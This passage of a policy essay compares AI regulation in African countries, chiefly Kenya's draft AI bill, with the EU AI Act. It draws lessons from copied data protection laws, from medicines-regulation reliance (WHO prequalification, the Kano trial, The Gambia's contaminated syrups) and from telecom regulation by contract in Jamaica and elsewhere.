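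Unlike the Act, the bill requires companies to assess how AI will affect jobs and treats agriculture as a critical sector. It may also be broader. The Act lists particular high-risk uses within a sector, such as deciding who gets a place at a school, whereas the digest describes high-risk systems as those used in sectors including healthcare, education, agriculture and finance. On that reading, an app that tells farmers when to plant could need a human rights assessment. Which systems count as high-risk will depend on regulations that have not been written yet.

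The Act relies on many existing institutions. Most companies that sell stand-alone high-risk systems will check these themselves against technical standards, independent auditors will examine certain products, and national authorities will inspect systems on the market. Kenya's bill would have one new office set the guidelines, carry out the audits and monitor the market. The office could delegate powers to existing regulators, and the clause allowing this might be the most useful in the bill.

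Suppose that 3,000 systems in Kenya count as high-risk and that the Commissioner has 30 inspectors, each able to audit eight systems a year. Auditing every system once would take twelve and a half years. If the office began with 300 systems used by public bodies, those would take fifteen months, or more than five years with only seven inspectors. According to a report described by the news site iAfrica, the bill's credibility depends on proper funding for the Commissioner from the first day. The digest lists parliament's allocation, grants and the office's own income as sources of money, but no guaranteed amount.

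The bill also relies heavily on criminal courts. Deploying a high-risk system without the required assessment could bring a fine of up to five million shillings, or about $40,000, and two years in prison. The maximum fine is roughly a thousandth of the Act's €35 million and would barely affect a frontier developer, but a Kenyan clinic manager would have good reason to fear both penalties. Kenya's judges seem willing to hear such cases. In February 2026 the High Court issued an order after an urgent petition argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights to privacy and equality, iAfrica reported.

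The digest mentions no separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Commissioner could demand information from AI providers, possibly including OpenAI or Google, but the bill would not make them produce the evaluations and risk assessments that the Act requires.

*Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) describes an Ethiopian draft proclamation that follows the Act's risk-based approach, bans certain systems and sets criminal penalties. Its weakness is that it gives regulatory powers to the Ethiopian AI Institute, which a 2022 regulation already allows to develop and market AI products, write national AI policy, help the police with AI-enabled crime and regulate private research. The institute was also drafting the new law.

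The EU requires its member states' authorities to be independent and impartial. An Ethiopian start-up competing with the institute would have to submit its product to a rival, and a citizen harmed by one of the institute's systems would have to complain to the institute itself. Even if the two laws had identical wording, the protection would be much weaker in Ethiopia. Ethiopanorama's *Bill looks to grant Comms Authority control over data privacy* reported that, when Ethiopia prepared its data protection law, officials similarly abandoned plans for a separate commission and divided its work between their own ministry and the communications regulator.

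### What became of the copied data protection laws

African countries have copied an EU digital law before. The GDPR, which took effect in 2018 and governs how organisations use personal data, spread both through legislatures that copied it and through companies that adopted its standards worldwide. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* credits copying by legislatures, while Crum gives more weight to companies such as Apple and Google.

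The copied laws have often gone unenforced. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a 2026 paper by Ayesha Bhatti for ITIF, an American think tank critical of EU technology rules, collects some of the few available figures from African regulators. In 2022 Cape Verde's authority approved more than 1,300 transfers of personal data abroad, about five every working day, and issued no fines. Kenya's authority reported a resource gap of 76 per cent under its plan for 2022 to 2025. Egypt passed its law in 2020 but had not set up an authority two years later.

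These figures are a few years old and cover only three countries, and a regulator can improve companies' behaviour without fining them. But the figures fit a wider pattern. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u write that many African countries with data protection laws either have no oversight body or have one without the money to enforce them. They fear that AI laws will have the same problem.

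A copied law can still be useful. Yilma and Wodajo summarise a study by Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska of Worldcoin, a company that collected biometric data from Kenyans for a digital identity scheme and breached the country's 2019 Data Protection Act several times. The study found the Act difficult to enforce, particularly in getting the data deleted. Without the Act, however, Kenya would have had little basis for accusing the company.

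Copying the GDPR also brought fewer benefits than its supporters might have hoped. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, and ITIF cites a study finding that digital trade rose by up to 14 per cent in countries with that status. When Bhatti wrote, 16 adequacy decisions were in force. Argentina and Uruguay were the only countries in the Global South to have one. No country in sub-Saharan Africa did, although Kenya had adopted a law modelled on the GDPR with the EU's active support.

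ITIF concludes that EU-style rules hold poorer countries back and that those countries should not copy them wholesale. Some of its economic evidence is weak. It cites a study in which restrictions on data flows cut South Africa's gross output by 9.1 per cent between 2013 and 2018, but nearly all of that period came before the GDPR took effect. Its figures on lost profits and reduced use of data come from European firms. Its evidence on enforcement is sounder, and African scholars who want more effective regulation of AI cite the same enforcement problem.

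Yilma and Mutung'u object that lawmakers adopt the EU's approach without first asking how companies and governments use AI in Africa, who controls the data and who bears the harm, though they do not regard the approach as inherently wrong. Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, calls this "normative mimicry" and argues that it reproduces colonial hierarchies. ITIF would respond to the shortage of inspectors with lighter rules, while these scholars would choose different rules, fitted to the harms people suffer and the institutions that exist.

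### What happens when the original changes

If a parliament had copied the Act in January 2026, dates included, its country's hospitals and banks would by August have faced duties that European ones do not face until December 2027 at the earliest. They would have had no finished technical standards to show them how to comply. The law would also have lacked the prohibitions that the EU added in July, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the changes. Companies could reasonably have asked why a small country was stricter than the EU, and the country's negotiators would have lost their best argument, that they were asking only for what the EU already required.

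Parliament could amend the law every time the EU does, but a busy legislature may take years over each round. It could instead make the law follow the EU's text automatically, but EU legislators could then change the country's law without consulting anyone who lives under it. A better method may be the one in Kenya's bill, which puts the general duties in the statute and leaves the classification criteria, forms and timelines to regulations, which a minister can revise much faster. But companies cannot tell from the statute what they will have to do, and a minister under pressure from a large supplier could quietly remove its product from the high-risk list.

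A country that copies a foreign AI law risks choosing one that is never enacted or that later changes. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy presents the EU Act, a Canadian AI and data act and a British AI regulation to member states as emerging best practice. Yilma and Wodajo note that Canada never enacted its bill and that the United Kingdom had not formally introduced a regulation. The EU Act has been enacted, but political pressure could change it again. According to Crum, opposition from Washington and similar signals from European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider pausing parts of it in 2025.

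### What a country gains by copying

The most practical argument for copying the EU AI Act is that the text already exists. A ministry with two lawyers would struggle to define a general-purpose model or decide what a safety evaluation should contain. It can take both from the EU, along with the code and guidelines that explain them. Critics who want an African model do not have one to copy. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but the convention covered each subject very briefly, and for years member states left it unratified and drew on European instruments instead. According to Yilma and Wodajo, the Union's AI strategy was mostly produced in a few months in 2024 and served mainly to present an African position in United Nations negotiations.

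Market access is a weaker reason. The Nairobi firm that ranks applicants for a German employer must follow the Act whether or not Kenya copies it. If Kenya did, the firm could use one set of procedures for all its customers, but Kenyan firms that never sell to Europe would have to meet the same requirements. The AI Act also has no counterpart to the GDPR's adequacy decisions, so a country cannot gain easier access for its companies by passing a similar law. A separate trade agreement could include that benefit, and a government that wants to copy the law for trade reasons should get the benefit in writing first.

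Copying the EU's requirements could help a country most by increasing its bargaining power. Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, argues that African governments are often moving early on AI and that their real danger is "governance without power". If a small country designs its own safety report, the report is expensive for a developer to produce and the developer has an excuse to refuse. If the country asks for a report the developer has already written for the AI Office, the developer only has to send a copy, perhaps after removing details that would help an attacker. Ten countries making the same request would be harder to ignore, and would give developers a reason to choose the second of Christoph's options and write reports that other regulators can use.

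This argument supports copying the duties on general-purpose models, but most of the drafts copy the risk tiers instead. Enforcing the tiers takes inspectors, auditors and standards, while requiring developers to hand over existing documents takes a clause in a statute or government contract and a few officials who can read the reports. The documents would not show whether a model gives correct doses in the local language, but they would show which languages the developer had tested, and a ministry could refuse to buy the model until its own language was among them.

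This approach fits experimentalist governance, Crum's alternative to the Brussels effect, in which countries set their own priorities, watch how one another's rules work and borrow selectively. Crum finds the Act itself open-ended enough to fit that description. A government could start with the documents and let its banking and health regulators use their existing powers over lenders and clinics. It could then decide about the risk tiers after December 2027, when European companies will be subject to them and it can learn from their experience.

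## Medicines and reliance on another country's regulator

For decades, medicines regulators in poorer countries have used other authorities' evaluations in reaching their own decisions, a practice they call reliance. The national authority stays responsible for its decision and can refuse a medicine that the other authority approved.

A company must normally register a medicine with a country's national authority before selling it there. The company submits a dossier, often thousands of pages long, on how it makes the medicine, how long the medicine keeps and what the clinical trials found. Chemists, doctors and statisticians read the dossier, inspectors visit the factory and a laboratory tests samples. Few low-income countries employ enough of these people, and most of the factories are abroad. *Registration and local production of essential medicines in Uganda* reports that imports made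 up 96 per cent of the medicines on Uganda's register in 2012, and that 60 per cent of those imports came from India. *An analysis of the registration of essential medicines in Namibia* reports that more than 700 dossiers were waiting there between 2011 and 2014, and that about 150 more arrived each year. To clear that queue in five years, the authority would have had to finish about 290 a year.

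### Sharing the assessment report

The World Health Organization (WHO) does part of this work for such countries through prequalification. It assesses a company's dossier, inspects the factory and any firm that ran the trials, and puts the medicine on a public list if it passes. United Nations agencies and the big health funds use the list to decide what to buy, so companies have a strong commercial reason to apply. Nearly 1,750 products, including vaccines and diagnostic tests as well as medicines, are on the list or have WHO's emergency approval, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO prequalification process usage and potential improvements* estimates that prequalification covers only about a tenth of the products on WHO's list of essential medicines.

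Medicines prequalified by WHO seem to be better. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* reports that in a 2008 survey of antimalarials, 3 of 83 prequalified samples failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 samples that were not prequalified. Careful manufacturers are probably more likely to apply for prequalification, so WHO's checks may not explain the whole difference.

Prequalification does not register a medicine in any country. For that, WHO and national authorities have used a collaborative procedure since 2013, described in WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*. The company sends the national authority the same dossier that WHO approved and lets WHO share its findings. Only named officials who have signed a confidentiality undertaking can then read WHO's assessment, inspection and test results, on a secure website. The authority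 agrees to decide within 90 days of getting access, and to tell WHO and the company within another 30 days. It does not have to repeat the full assessment or visit the factory.

A parallel procedure covers medicines that a trusted regulator has approved, such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) or its Swiss or Australian counterpart. The company, or WHO with the regulator's agreement, gives the national authority the full assessment and inspection reports (WHO, *Regulation and Prequalification*). The authority has 90 working days to decide on a new medicine and 30 to decide on a later change to it (Santos, 2026, *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance*). By November 2025, 65 countries had joined, including Malawi, Mali and The Gambia. Because the reports contain trade secrets, WHO lets the manufacturer decide whether they can be shared (WHO, 2018).

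### EU assessments for patients outside the EU

Trusted regulators mostly assess medicines for their own patients. A company with a treatment for a disease that is rare in Europe has little reason to apply there, and if it doesn't, other countries have no European assessment to rely on. EU legislators addressed this in 2004 with a procedure now called EU-Medicines for all, or EU-M4all. Under this procedure, EMA assesses medicines for use outside the EU to the same standards as medicines for Europeans, according to EMA's *Medicines for use outside the European Union*.

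WHO experts and regulators from the countries where patients will take the medicine join the assessment. EMA then publishes an opinion on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The opinion does not authorise the medicine anywhere. WHO can use it to prequalify the medicine by a shorter route, and national authorities can rely on it through the collaborative procedure.

Companies made little use of EU-M4all at first. *Article 58* (Brennan, 2016) described limited success after the first ten years. Still, the first ten positive opinions led to 138 national approvals, 75 of them in Africa, across 90 countries.

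### How much time reliance saves

Reliance usually makes the national review much shorter. Neighbouring countries can also save time by assessing a medicine together, as the East African Community does. *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (allAfrica, 2026) gives figures for this.

| Route | Time to a decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary registration, low- and middle-income countries | 4 to 7 years | *An analysis of the registration of essential medicines in Namibia* |
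| Ordinary registration, high-income countries | 1 to 2 years | *An analysis of the registration of essential medicines in Namibia* |
| Collaborative procedure, prequalified products | median of 90 days, against about 2 years without it | Rethink Priorities |
| Collaborative procedure, products approved by a trusted regulator | yearly medians of 76 to 131 working days, 2021–2025 | Santos |
| East African joint assessment | median of 553 days in 2015 and 259 in 2023 | allAfrica |

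The range of four to seven years rests partly on older work, including *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Ahonkhai, Martins and colleagues, 2016), and some authorities have become faster since. In 2025, authorities registered 53 per cent of prequalified products by the collaborative deadline, short of WHO's goal of 60 per cent.

Companies choose which products to put through the procedure and where, so the fastest registrations may also be the easiest. The approval times also leave out the reference assessment, which has to be finished first. An example WHO often cites is lenacapavir, a long-acting injection that prevents HIV infection. Zambia approved it on 4 November 2025 after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe followed after 18, but EMA had spent much of that year assessing it. South Africa started its own review in March, in parallel with EMA's,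 and approved the injection at the end of October, a few days before Zambia. Reliance therefore gave Zambia the same result for far less work, but Zambians did not get lenacapavir any sooner than they would have from a full review by a strong authority.

### How WHO rates national regulators

An authority that relies on another regulator's report still has to read it critically, confirm that the product on sale is the one in the report, and keep fake medicines out of shops. WHO rates authorities on these and other tasks with a benchmarking tool of more than 250 indicators, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Achieves Major Milestone in Medicines Regulation Reaching WHO Maturity Level 3*. The functions covered include registration, inspection, laboratory testing, oversight of clinical trials and monitoring of side effects.

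The ratings run from 1 to 4. An authority at level 1 has only some elements of a regulatory system, and one at level 2 performs some of the essential functions. At level 3 the system is stable, well-functioning and integrated, and at level 4 it is advanced and keeps improving, according to WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*.

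In December 2025, 19 countries were at level 3 or 4. WHO evaluates the most advanced authorities separately, under a scheme that is replacing its older category of "stringent" regulators. Including them brings the total to 62 of WHO's 194 member states. Mozambique became the tenth African country at level 3 in August 2026, leaving more than forty others on the continent below that level.

These countries are also exposed to problems at the institutions they rely on. After cuts in foreign aid, WHO's regulation and prequalification department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025. It met most of its targets for medicines that year but missed several for vaccines.

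### Repeating stability tests for hot climates

Some evidence from one country does not apply in another, however good the original regulator was. Medicines break down faster in heat and moisture, so a company has to show how long its product keeps in the conditions where people will store it. Regulators divide the world into climatic zones, and the company stores samples at 25°C and 60 per cent relative humidity for temperate countries, 30°C and 65 per cent for hot and humid ones, and 30°C and 75 per cent for very humid ones such as Brazil and much of South-East Asia. The company usually needs at least a year of results when it applies, and it continues testing until the end of the shelf life it proposes.

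Chemists use the Arrhenius equation to estimate how temperature affects the speed of a reaction. The speed is proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the energy needed to start the reaction, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. If E is 83 kilojoules per mole, a common assumption, a medicine breaks down about 1.7 times as fast at 30°C as at 25°C. A tablet that stays within its limits for 36 months at 25°C in Paris would therefore last about 21 months in a store at 30°C, and less if moisture also damages it. A country that accepted the European expiry date would let pharmacists sell weakened tablets for up to 15 months. Weak doses of antimalarials also help resistant parasites survive.

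The small regulator does not need to repeat the clinical trials, since a drug that kills malaria parasites in one country will usually kill them in another. It asks for new evidence only where local conditions change the answer, as they do for storage. The company can run the storage test in Basel or Mumbai, in a cabinet set to the small country's climate, so the regulator does not need its own laboratory.

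### Kano in 1996

In 1996 a meningitis epidemic swept northern Nigeria. The American drug company Pfizer sent a team to a hospital in Kano, where it treated 200 children. Half received trovafloxacin (later sold as Trovan), an antibiotic that no regulator had yet approved, and half received ceftriaxone, an established drug. Eleven children died, five on Trovan and six on ceftriaxone. Others went deaf or blind or suffered brain damage.

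Meningitis can itself be fatal, so the deaths in Pfizer's trial of Trovan in Kano, Nigeria, do not show that Trovan was the worse drug. The complaints were mainly about consent. Families said nobody had told them that the treatment was experimental, or that Médecins Sans Frontières was offering a proven treatment in the same hospital. They also accused Pfizer of giving too little ceftriaxone, which would have made Trovan look better. Pfizer replied that it had the Nigerian government's approval and the parents' spoken consent, and that Trovan had saved lives. The Washington Post later reported that the letter giving ethical approval for the trial was backdated and that the hospital had no ethics committee at the time. In 2009 Pfizer settled with Kano State for $75 million without admitting wrongdoing.

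Relying on another country's regulator could not have helped in the Kano trial, because no regulator had finished evaluating Trovan and the trial was meant to produce evidence for that evaluation. Only officials in Kano could have checked what the parents were told. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Trovan for adults in 1997 but never for children, and restricted it in 1999 after reports of liver failure. Those decisions protected American patients but came too late to help the families in Kano.

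### The Gambia in 2022

Between June and September 2022, 82 Gambian children developed acute kidney injury and 66 of them died, according to Bittaye, Jallow and colleagues, who studied the outbreak in six of the country's seven regions. A government taskforce later put the deaths at at least 70 and blamed four syrups imported from India, according to AFP's *Gambia Finds Indian Cough Syrups Caused 70 Infant Deaths* (2023).

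The syrups contained diethylene glycol, a toxic industrial solvent that can end up in medicines when a manufacturer buys cheap or untested ingredients. Laboratories working for WHO found concentrations between 1 and 21.3 per cent, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Gambia Mandates Pre-shipment Quality Testing for All Medicines Exported from India*. At the highest concentration, a 5 ml teaspoon held about a gram. Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, in *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*, describe such poisonings as a particular threat to low-income countries. Earlier outbreaks mostly came from locally made medicines. Gambiana's *US probe blames Indian-made syrups for deaths of 66 children in Gambia* quotes American investigators calling this one of the first on record from imports.

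No one in the exporting or importing country had independently tested the syrups. The importers had not registered them with the Gambian authority, but a pharmacist approved the import anyway. The government dismissed the head of the authority. Malagen's *AKI Tragedy Exposed*, an investigation by Gambian journalists, describes a listing system that required importers to give only basic facts about the supplier and the medicine. The Gambia had no laboratory that could have detected the solvent.

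The director of the Indian manufacturer, Maiden Pharmaceuticals, said in a statement that the company had export approvals and did not sell the syrups in India (Cham, 2022, *Indian Maiden Pharmaceuticals Company finally speaks amid pressure*). Indian inspectors who visited the factory after the deaths found that it could not produce its manufacturing and testing logs. Even so, India's regulator told WHO that December that samples of all four products had passed its tests. A Gambian parliamentary committee concluded that the company was culpable, according to Fortune India.

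Importing countries can easily mistake an export approval for an evaluation. India had approved the syrups for export but had not evaluated them for its own patients. Since 1969, WHO has run a certification scheme that lets an importing country ask the exporter's regulator whether a medicine is on sale in the exporting country. The answer for these syrups would have given Gambian officials good reason to stop the shipment.

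The Gambia now requires an approved laboratory to test medicines from India before shipment, and importers need the test certificate to collect their goods from the port. Wholesalers protested in The Voice's *PAG* that stricter testing rules would bankrupt pharmacies. Their spokesman asked why medicines good enough for Europe should need more tests in The Gambia. This is a fair argument for reliance, but the wholesalers buy through middlemen, so without a certificate that accompanies the goods, an official cannot tell whether a box holds the medicine that European regulators approved.

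### Who reports side effects

Trials of a few thousand people miss rare side effects, so regulators keep monitoring a medicine after approving it. Governments began pooling reports of side effects in 1968, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children. The WHO programme that collects these reports now has 182 member countries and territories. A nurse or patient reports a suspected reaction to the national centre, which sends it to VigiBase, a database that WHO runs with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. VigiBase holds 44.7 million reports.

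Analysts look for reactions that appear more often in reports on one medicine than in reports on all medicines. Suppose VigiBase has 2,000 reports about an antimalarial, and 1 per cent of its reports on all medicines mention kidney failure. The analysts would expect about 20 reports of kidney failure with the antimalarial. If they find 60, they investigate. With only 100 reports on the medicine, they would expect one, and finding three would mean little, because chance produces three or more about 8 per cent of the time. The real method is more refined, but it also needs many reports.

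WHO's African Region has about 15 per cent of the world's people, but it sent only 82,059 of the 3.2 million reports of suspected side effects that VigiBase, WHO's global database, received in 2025, or 2.6 per cent. That is roughly 65 reports per million people, compared with about 1,600 per million in the Americas. Both regions include countries at different income levels, such as South Africa in the African Region and Haiti in the Americas, so the rate for low-income countries alone could be lower still.

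If a medicine sold worldwide damages the liver, reports from Europe and the Americas will show it, and Malawians will benefit without having sent any reports themselves. Those reports do not help with a reaction that depends on malnutrition or a tropical infection, or with a bad product sold in one small country, as in The Gambia, where only local reports could have raised the alarm.

### The African Medicines Agency

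African governments have tried to share assessors as well as reports. Assessors working jointly have recommended 158 products in East Africa since 2015 and 211 in southern Africa since 2013, but companies must still register each product in every country. The African Union set up the African Medicines Agency in 2019 to coordinate this work across the continent.

The agency, based in Kigali, has only just started operating. In October 2026 it inaugurated seven technical committees, on subjects including the evaluation of medicines, clinical trials, inspections, laboratories and safety monitoring, according to allAfrica. A pilot of continental assessment had already recommended twelve products. National authorities, not the agency, will decide whether to approve medicines. The agency also doesn't yet cover the whole continent, and in October the AIDS Healthcare Foundation was still urging governments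 to ratify its treaty (Hir 2026, *AHF urges African nations to strengthen medicines regulation*). Health ministers in WHO's African Region adopted a ten-year strategy for stronger regulation in August, according to Channel Africa's *African Health Ministers adopt 10-year strategy to boost medical product regulation*.

One of the seven committees deals with medical devices, diagnostics and emerging technologies. Its remit could reasonably include an AI clinic assistant that suggests doses, although the announcement does not mention AI.

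### How far the comparison with AI holds

To treat a frontier model like a medicine, a ministry would first have to know that its clinics were using the same model somebody had evaluated. The collaborative procedure depends on the medicine being the same as the one evaluated, and the company must report any later change. A tablet's formula rarely changes, but a developer can alter a model on its own servers without any clinic noticing. It may also replace the model within the procedure's 90 working days, or 18 weeks.

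Contracts can solve part of this. A ministry can require the local supplier to stay on a named version, announce any change and rerun a fixed set of dosing questions before switching. The FDA already lets makers of AI-based medical devices agree with it in advance on planned changes and the tests each must pass. Open-weight models are easier to check than tablets because a technician can confirm in minutes that a hospital's copy is identical to the published file. If the hospital has trained its copy further, this check will show that it differs but not whether it is worse.

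The lack of a trusted reference evaluation is a bigger obstacle. EMA sees the full data, can have the factory inspected and can refuse the product. Most AI safety institutes cannot refuse a model, and the EU's AI Office, which has stronger powers, uses them to protect people in the EU. A ministry that relied on a developer's own safety report would be taking the developer's word, much as the Gambian importers took the manufacturer's.

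The medicines system shows how to build what is missing for AI. EU-M4all is a precedent for giving a European body a mandate to evaluate products for patients elsewhere, with the participation of experts from those patients' countries. The collaborative procedure offers a way round the confidentiality problem, since a developer could consent to an institute sharing its unredacted findings with named officials in Malawi under a signed undertaking. Neither would achieve much unless developers wanted their models evaluated. Manufacturers accept prequalification because the health funds spend billions of dollars on products that have it. If the funders that pay for clinic assistants bought only those built on evaluated models, developers would have a similar reason to cooperate, though a much weaker one, because clinics in poor countries bring them little revenue.

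Medicines also come with a dose and a list of conditions they treat, and trials tested them for those uses. Doctors sometimes prescribe them for other purposes, but only a narrow range. A general chatbot has no such limits, so no evaluation could cover everything people ask it. An AI assistant for clinics is more like a medicine, because its supplier can define which drugs it covers, in which languages and for which staff. A regulator could then approve it only for those uses. Relying on another country's regulator therefore suits a product built for one purpose much better than the frontier model underneath it.

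Stability testing is the closest parallel. A model's performance in English may be as poor a guide to its answers in Chichewa as a test at 25°C is to how a medicine keeps at 30°C. In both cases the company can do the extra testing anywhere. For medicines, one test at 30°C and 75 per cent humidity is enough for nearly every hot country, since a product that survives the harshest conditions will survive milder ones. But languages have no equivalent worst case, because a model that gives correct doses in Hausa may still get them wrong in Amharic. Developers therefore have to test each language.

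### The harm from delay and the harm from unsafe approval

Delayed approval also kills people, though nobody can identify the individual victims. In Namibia, slow registration delayed newer HIV medicines, including children's versions. Suppose a new malaria medicine would save 400 more lives a year in a country than existing treatment does. If the authority takes two years to review it, rather than 90 days by relying on another country's regulator, about 700 more people die during the extra 21 months.

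The longer review is worth the wait only if it catches a fault that the reference regulator missed. If the chance of this is one in a hundred, the fault would have to kill 70,000 people to justify the wait. Even if the chance is one in ten, it would have to kill 7,000. A second full review is very hard to defend for an important medicine that a good regulator has already examined.

The same calculation leads to the opposite conclusion for the Gambian syrups. Children with coughs lose almost nothing by waiting for a syrup, so any check that might have found the solvent was worth the delay. The harm from a delay also depends on what patients can use in the meantime. In Kano the epidemic was urgent, but the hospital already had effective drugs, so the children did not need Trovan in particular.

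The same comparison applies to the clinic assistant from the earlier example, whose dosing mistake in the local language caused 14 extra deaths a month across 140 clinics. Suppose that its other advice prevents 28 deaths a month, so that even with the fault it saves a net 14 lives a month. If the ministry releases it at once and finds the fault after three months, it saves 42 lives in that time. If the ministry first spends a month testing doses in the local language and has the fault corrected, the assistant saves nobody in the first month and 56 people in the next two. Testing first saves more lives if it takes less than six weeks.

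The ministry does not know beforehand whether the assistant has a fault. If only one assistant in five has a fault this serious, testing saves lives overall only when it takes less than about eight days (a fifth of six weeks). That is enough time for a small test, since a pharmacist who spends five minutes on each answer can check 500 in about 42 hours, roughly a working week. A year-long review like the one used for drug registration would cause far more deaths than it prevented.

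The ministry can also limit harm after release. Gambian volunteers had to go from house to house to collect the syrups, whereas a supplier can switch off an assistant on its own servers within hours. The ministry can therefore accept more uncertainty before approving such an assistant, provided that clinics report errors quickly enough for a shutdown to prevent further harm. It should be stricter with copies that run on hospitals' own machines, because somebody has to find and update them one at a time.

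## Telecommunications licences and shared regulators

A telephone regulator has more power over a foreign company than a medicines regulator, which can stop a shipment at the port. A foreign telephone company cannot serve anyone until it has a licence, radio frequencies, and cables and towers inside the country. When poorer states began selling their telephone companies to foreign firms in the late 1980s, this power was enough to deter buyers.

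The states needed the buyers' money. They had invested too little in the networks they ran, and a telephone cost about $2,000 on Bolivia's black market, according to the economist Pablo Spiller in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*.

### What investors and the public feared

Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, trace the investors' fear to three features of the business. A buried cable is worth little anywhere else, so investors cannot recover the money spent on it. A second network in the same town is rarely profitable, so there are few suppliers. Almost everybody buys the service, so its price becomes an election issue. Steel mills also require large sunk investments, but few voters know the price of steel, so it is less politically sensitive.

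A company might spend $100 million on a network it could resell for only $10 million. If running the network costs $20 million a year and investors want a 15 per cent return, the company needs $35 million a year from its customers. Once the network is built, a government facing an election can cap prices so that revenue falls to $22 million. The company will keep operating, because the $2 million left after running costs is more than the $1.5 million it would earn by selling the network and investing the $10 million elsewhere. But it won't build another line. Investors who foresee this stay away, even if the government never threatens to confiscate the network.

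After Jamaica became independent in 1962, its government told the Jamaica Telephone Company that it wanted tougher terms when the licence expired in 1966 and would grant no more price rises. The parent company stopped investing and later sold its stake. A new utility commission then set prices, and by the early 1970s it was holding them so low that private utilities stopped expanding and the state took them over. The commission once refused the telephone company an increase that the government wanted to grant, so the government taxed telephone calls and paid the company a subsidy of the same amount.

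The public had the opposite fear, that a foreign monopolist would charge what it liked and use its better lawyers and engineers to overwhelm any regulator. In *Globalisation and Regulatory Autonomy in Small Developing States*, Lodge and Stirton (2002) quote a description of the Caribbean's position as "tele-colonial domination" but find this too simple.

### Fitting regulation to a country's institutions

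In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that very different procedures can work if something restrains the government from acting arbitrarily. Without such a restraint, companies do not make long-term investments. The restraint has to come from institutions the country already has, and where these are weak it may need to be rigid. In some countries, public ownership may be the only feasible choice.

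In Jamaica, the governing party controls parliament and can pass a law to reverse any court ruling about a regulator, so a company's right to challenge the regulator in court gave it little protection. But Jamaican courts had a long record of upholding contracts, including contracts with the state, so the rules were safer in a contract. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) explains that the British system also relies on the courts' respect for contracts. British licences, however, include procedures for changing the terms without the company's consent. Chile wrote detailed limits on its regulators into legislation.

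Argentina sold its network during an economic crisis, without first building any such protection. The government offered buyers a 16 per cent return but dropped the offer after parliament objected, and it changed the licences unilaterally a few months after the sale. Only three outside investors wanted to take over the Argentine companies, whereas at least eight international telephone companies were interested in Venezuela's.

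Five countries are too few to prove a general rule, and it is easy to call institutions credible after investment has arrived. But the argument explains why an independent agency, which international advisers often recommended, was neither necessary nor sufficient. Estache and Goicoechea (2006) found that countries could attract private operators without one. In developing countries, operators arrived on average shortly before regulators.

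### Regulation by contract and how it failed

Regulation by contract puts the rules on prices, investment and service into the licence itself, so that neither side can change them alone. In 1988 Jamaica issued five licences to a new company, Telecommunications of Jamaica, which the British firm Cable & Wireless soon controlled. The company got a 25-year monopoly on the wired network, with an option to renew for another 25. The minister had to adjust prices every year so that profit after tax stayed between 17.5 and 20 per cent of shareholders' equity. Arbitrators settled disputes and also had to keep profit within that range. The government could not challenge the company's costs or disallow its investments.

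These terms deliberately left officials almost no discretion. They also gave the company a reason to overbuild, since every extra $10 million of equity entitled it to at least another $1.75 million a year, whether or not anybody needed the new equipment. Spiller and Sampson (1993), in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, admitted that the system looked inefficient in the abstract but defended it as a pragmatic response to Jamaican politics. Telephone service had improved greatly.

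Spiller warned in 1992 that such a high return over such a long monopoly might tempt a later government to renegotiate, and by 1999 one had. The licences were unclear about which services the monopoly covered. In 1990 the prime minister had promised to extend the monopoly to get a good price for the state's last shares, but the government shelved the bill because of the hostility it met. In 1998 a new minister licensed five internet firms to use satellite links, and some began carrying international calls over the internet, bypassing the company's exchange.

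American carriers had been paying 57.5 cents a minute to have their customers' calls delivered in Jamaica, and these payments financed most of the guaranteed profit. The American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), then ordered carriers to pay no more than 19 cents by January 2001, which no contract between Jamaica and Cable & Wireless could prevent. On 100 million minutes a year, the order would cut the company's income from these calls from $57.5 million to $19 million.

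Cable & Wireless gave up its monopoly in Jamaica in 1999, in return for an agreement that included detailed drafting instructions for the new telecommunications act. The market opened in three phases over three years, and two mobile companies paid $47.5 million and $45 million for spectrum. The licence's guaranteed minimum return still applied for a time, and in June 2000 the company asked for higher prices because its return would otherwise fall below that minimum, according to the Office of Utilities Regulation's *Evaluation of CWJ's Tariff Application 2000/2001 and Recommendations* (2000). Some people elsewhere in the Caribbean thought Jamaica had been "taken to the cleaners". But Trinidad and Tobago refused a similar deal with its own monopolist, and in late 2001 that monopoly was intact and lawsuits were holding up reform.

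A contract can therefore fail because the government ignores it, as in Argentina, or because it lasts longer than the technology it describes, as in Jamaica. Outside arbitration also has risks. In September 2005 the government of Belize signed an "Accommodation Agreement" with the country's telephone company, then amended it twice in fifteen months. By 2008 the two were before a tribunal of the LCIA, a London arbitration body. Mehranvar and Brauch (2026) warn that if a contract omits domestic law, arbitrators may apply international standards that protect foreign investors more than the country's own law does. They recommend that the host state's law govern the contract and that its courts settle any open questions about that law.

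Allen (2022) argues that firms that can take their disputes abroad no longer have a stake in better local courts, which over time gives the government less reason to improve them. But a poor state may need the investment too badly to wait until its courts improve.

### The WTO reference paper

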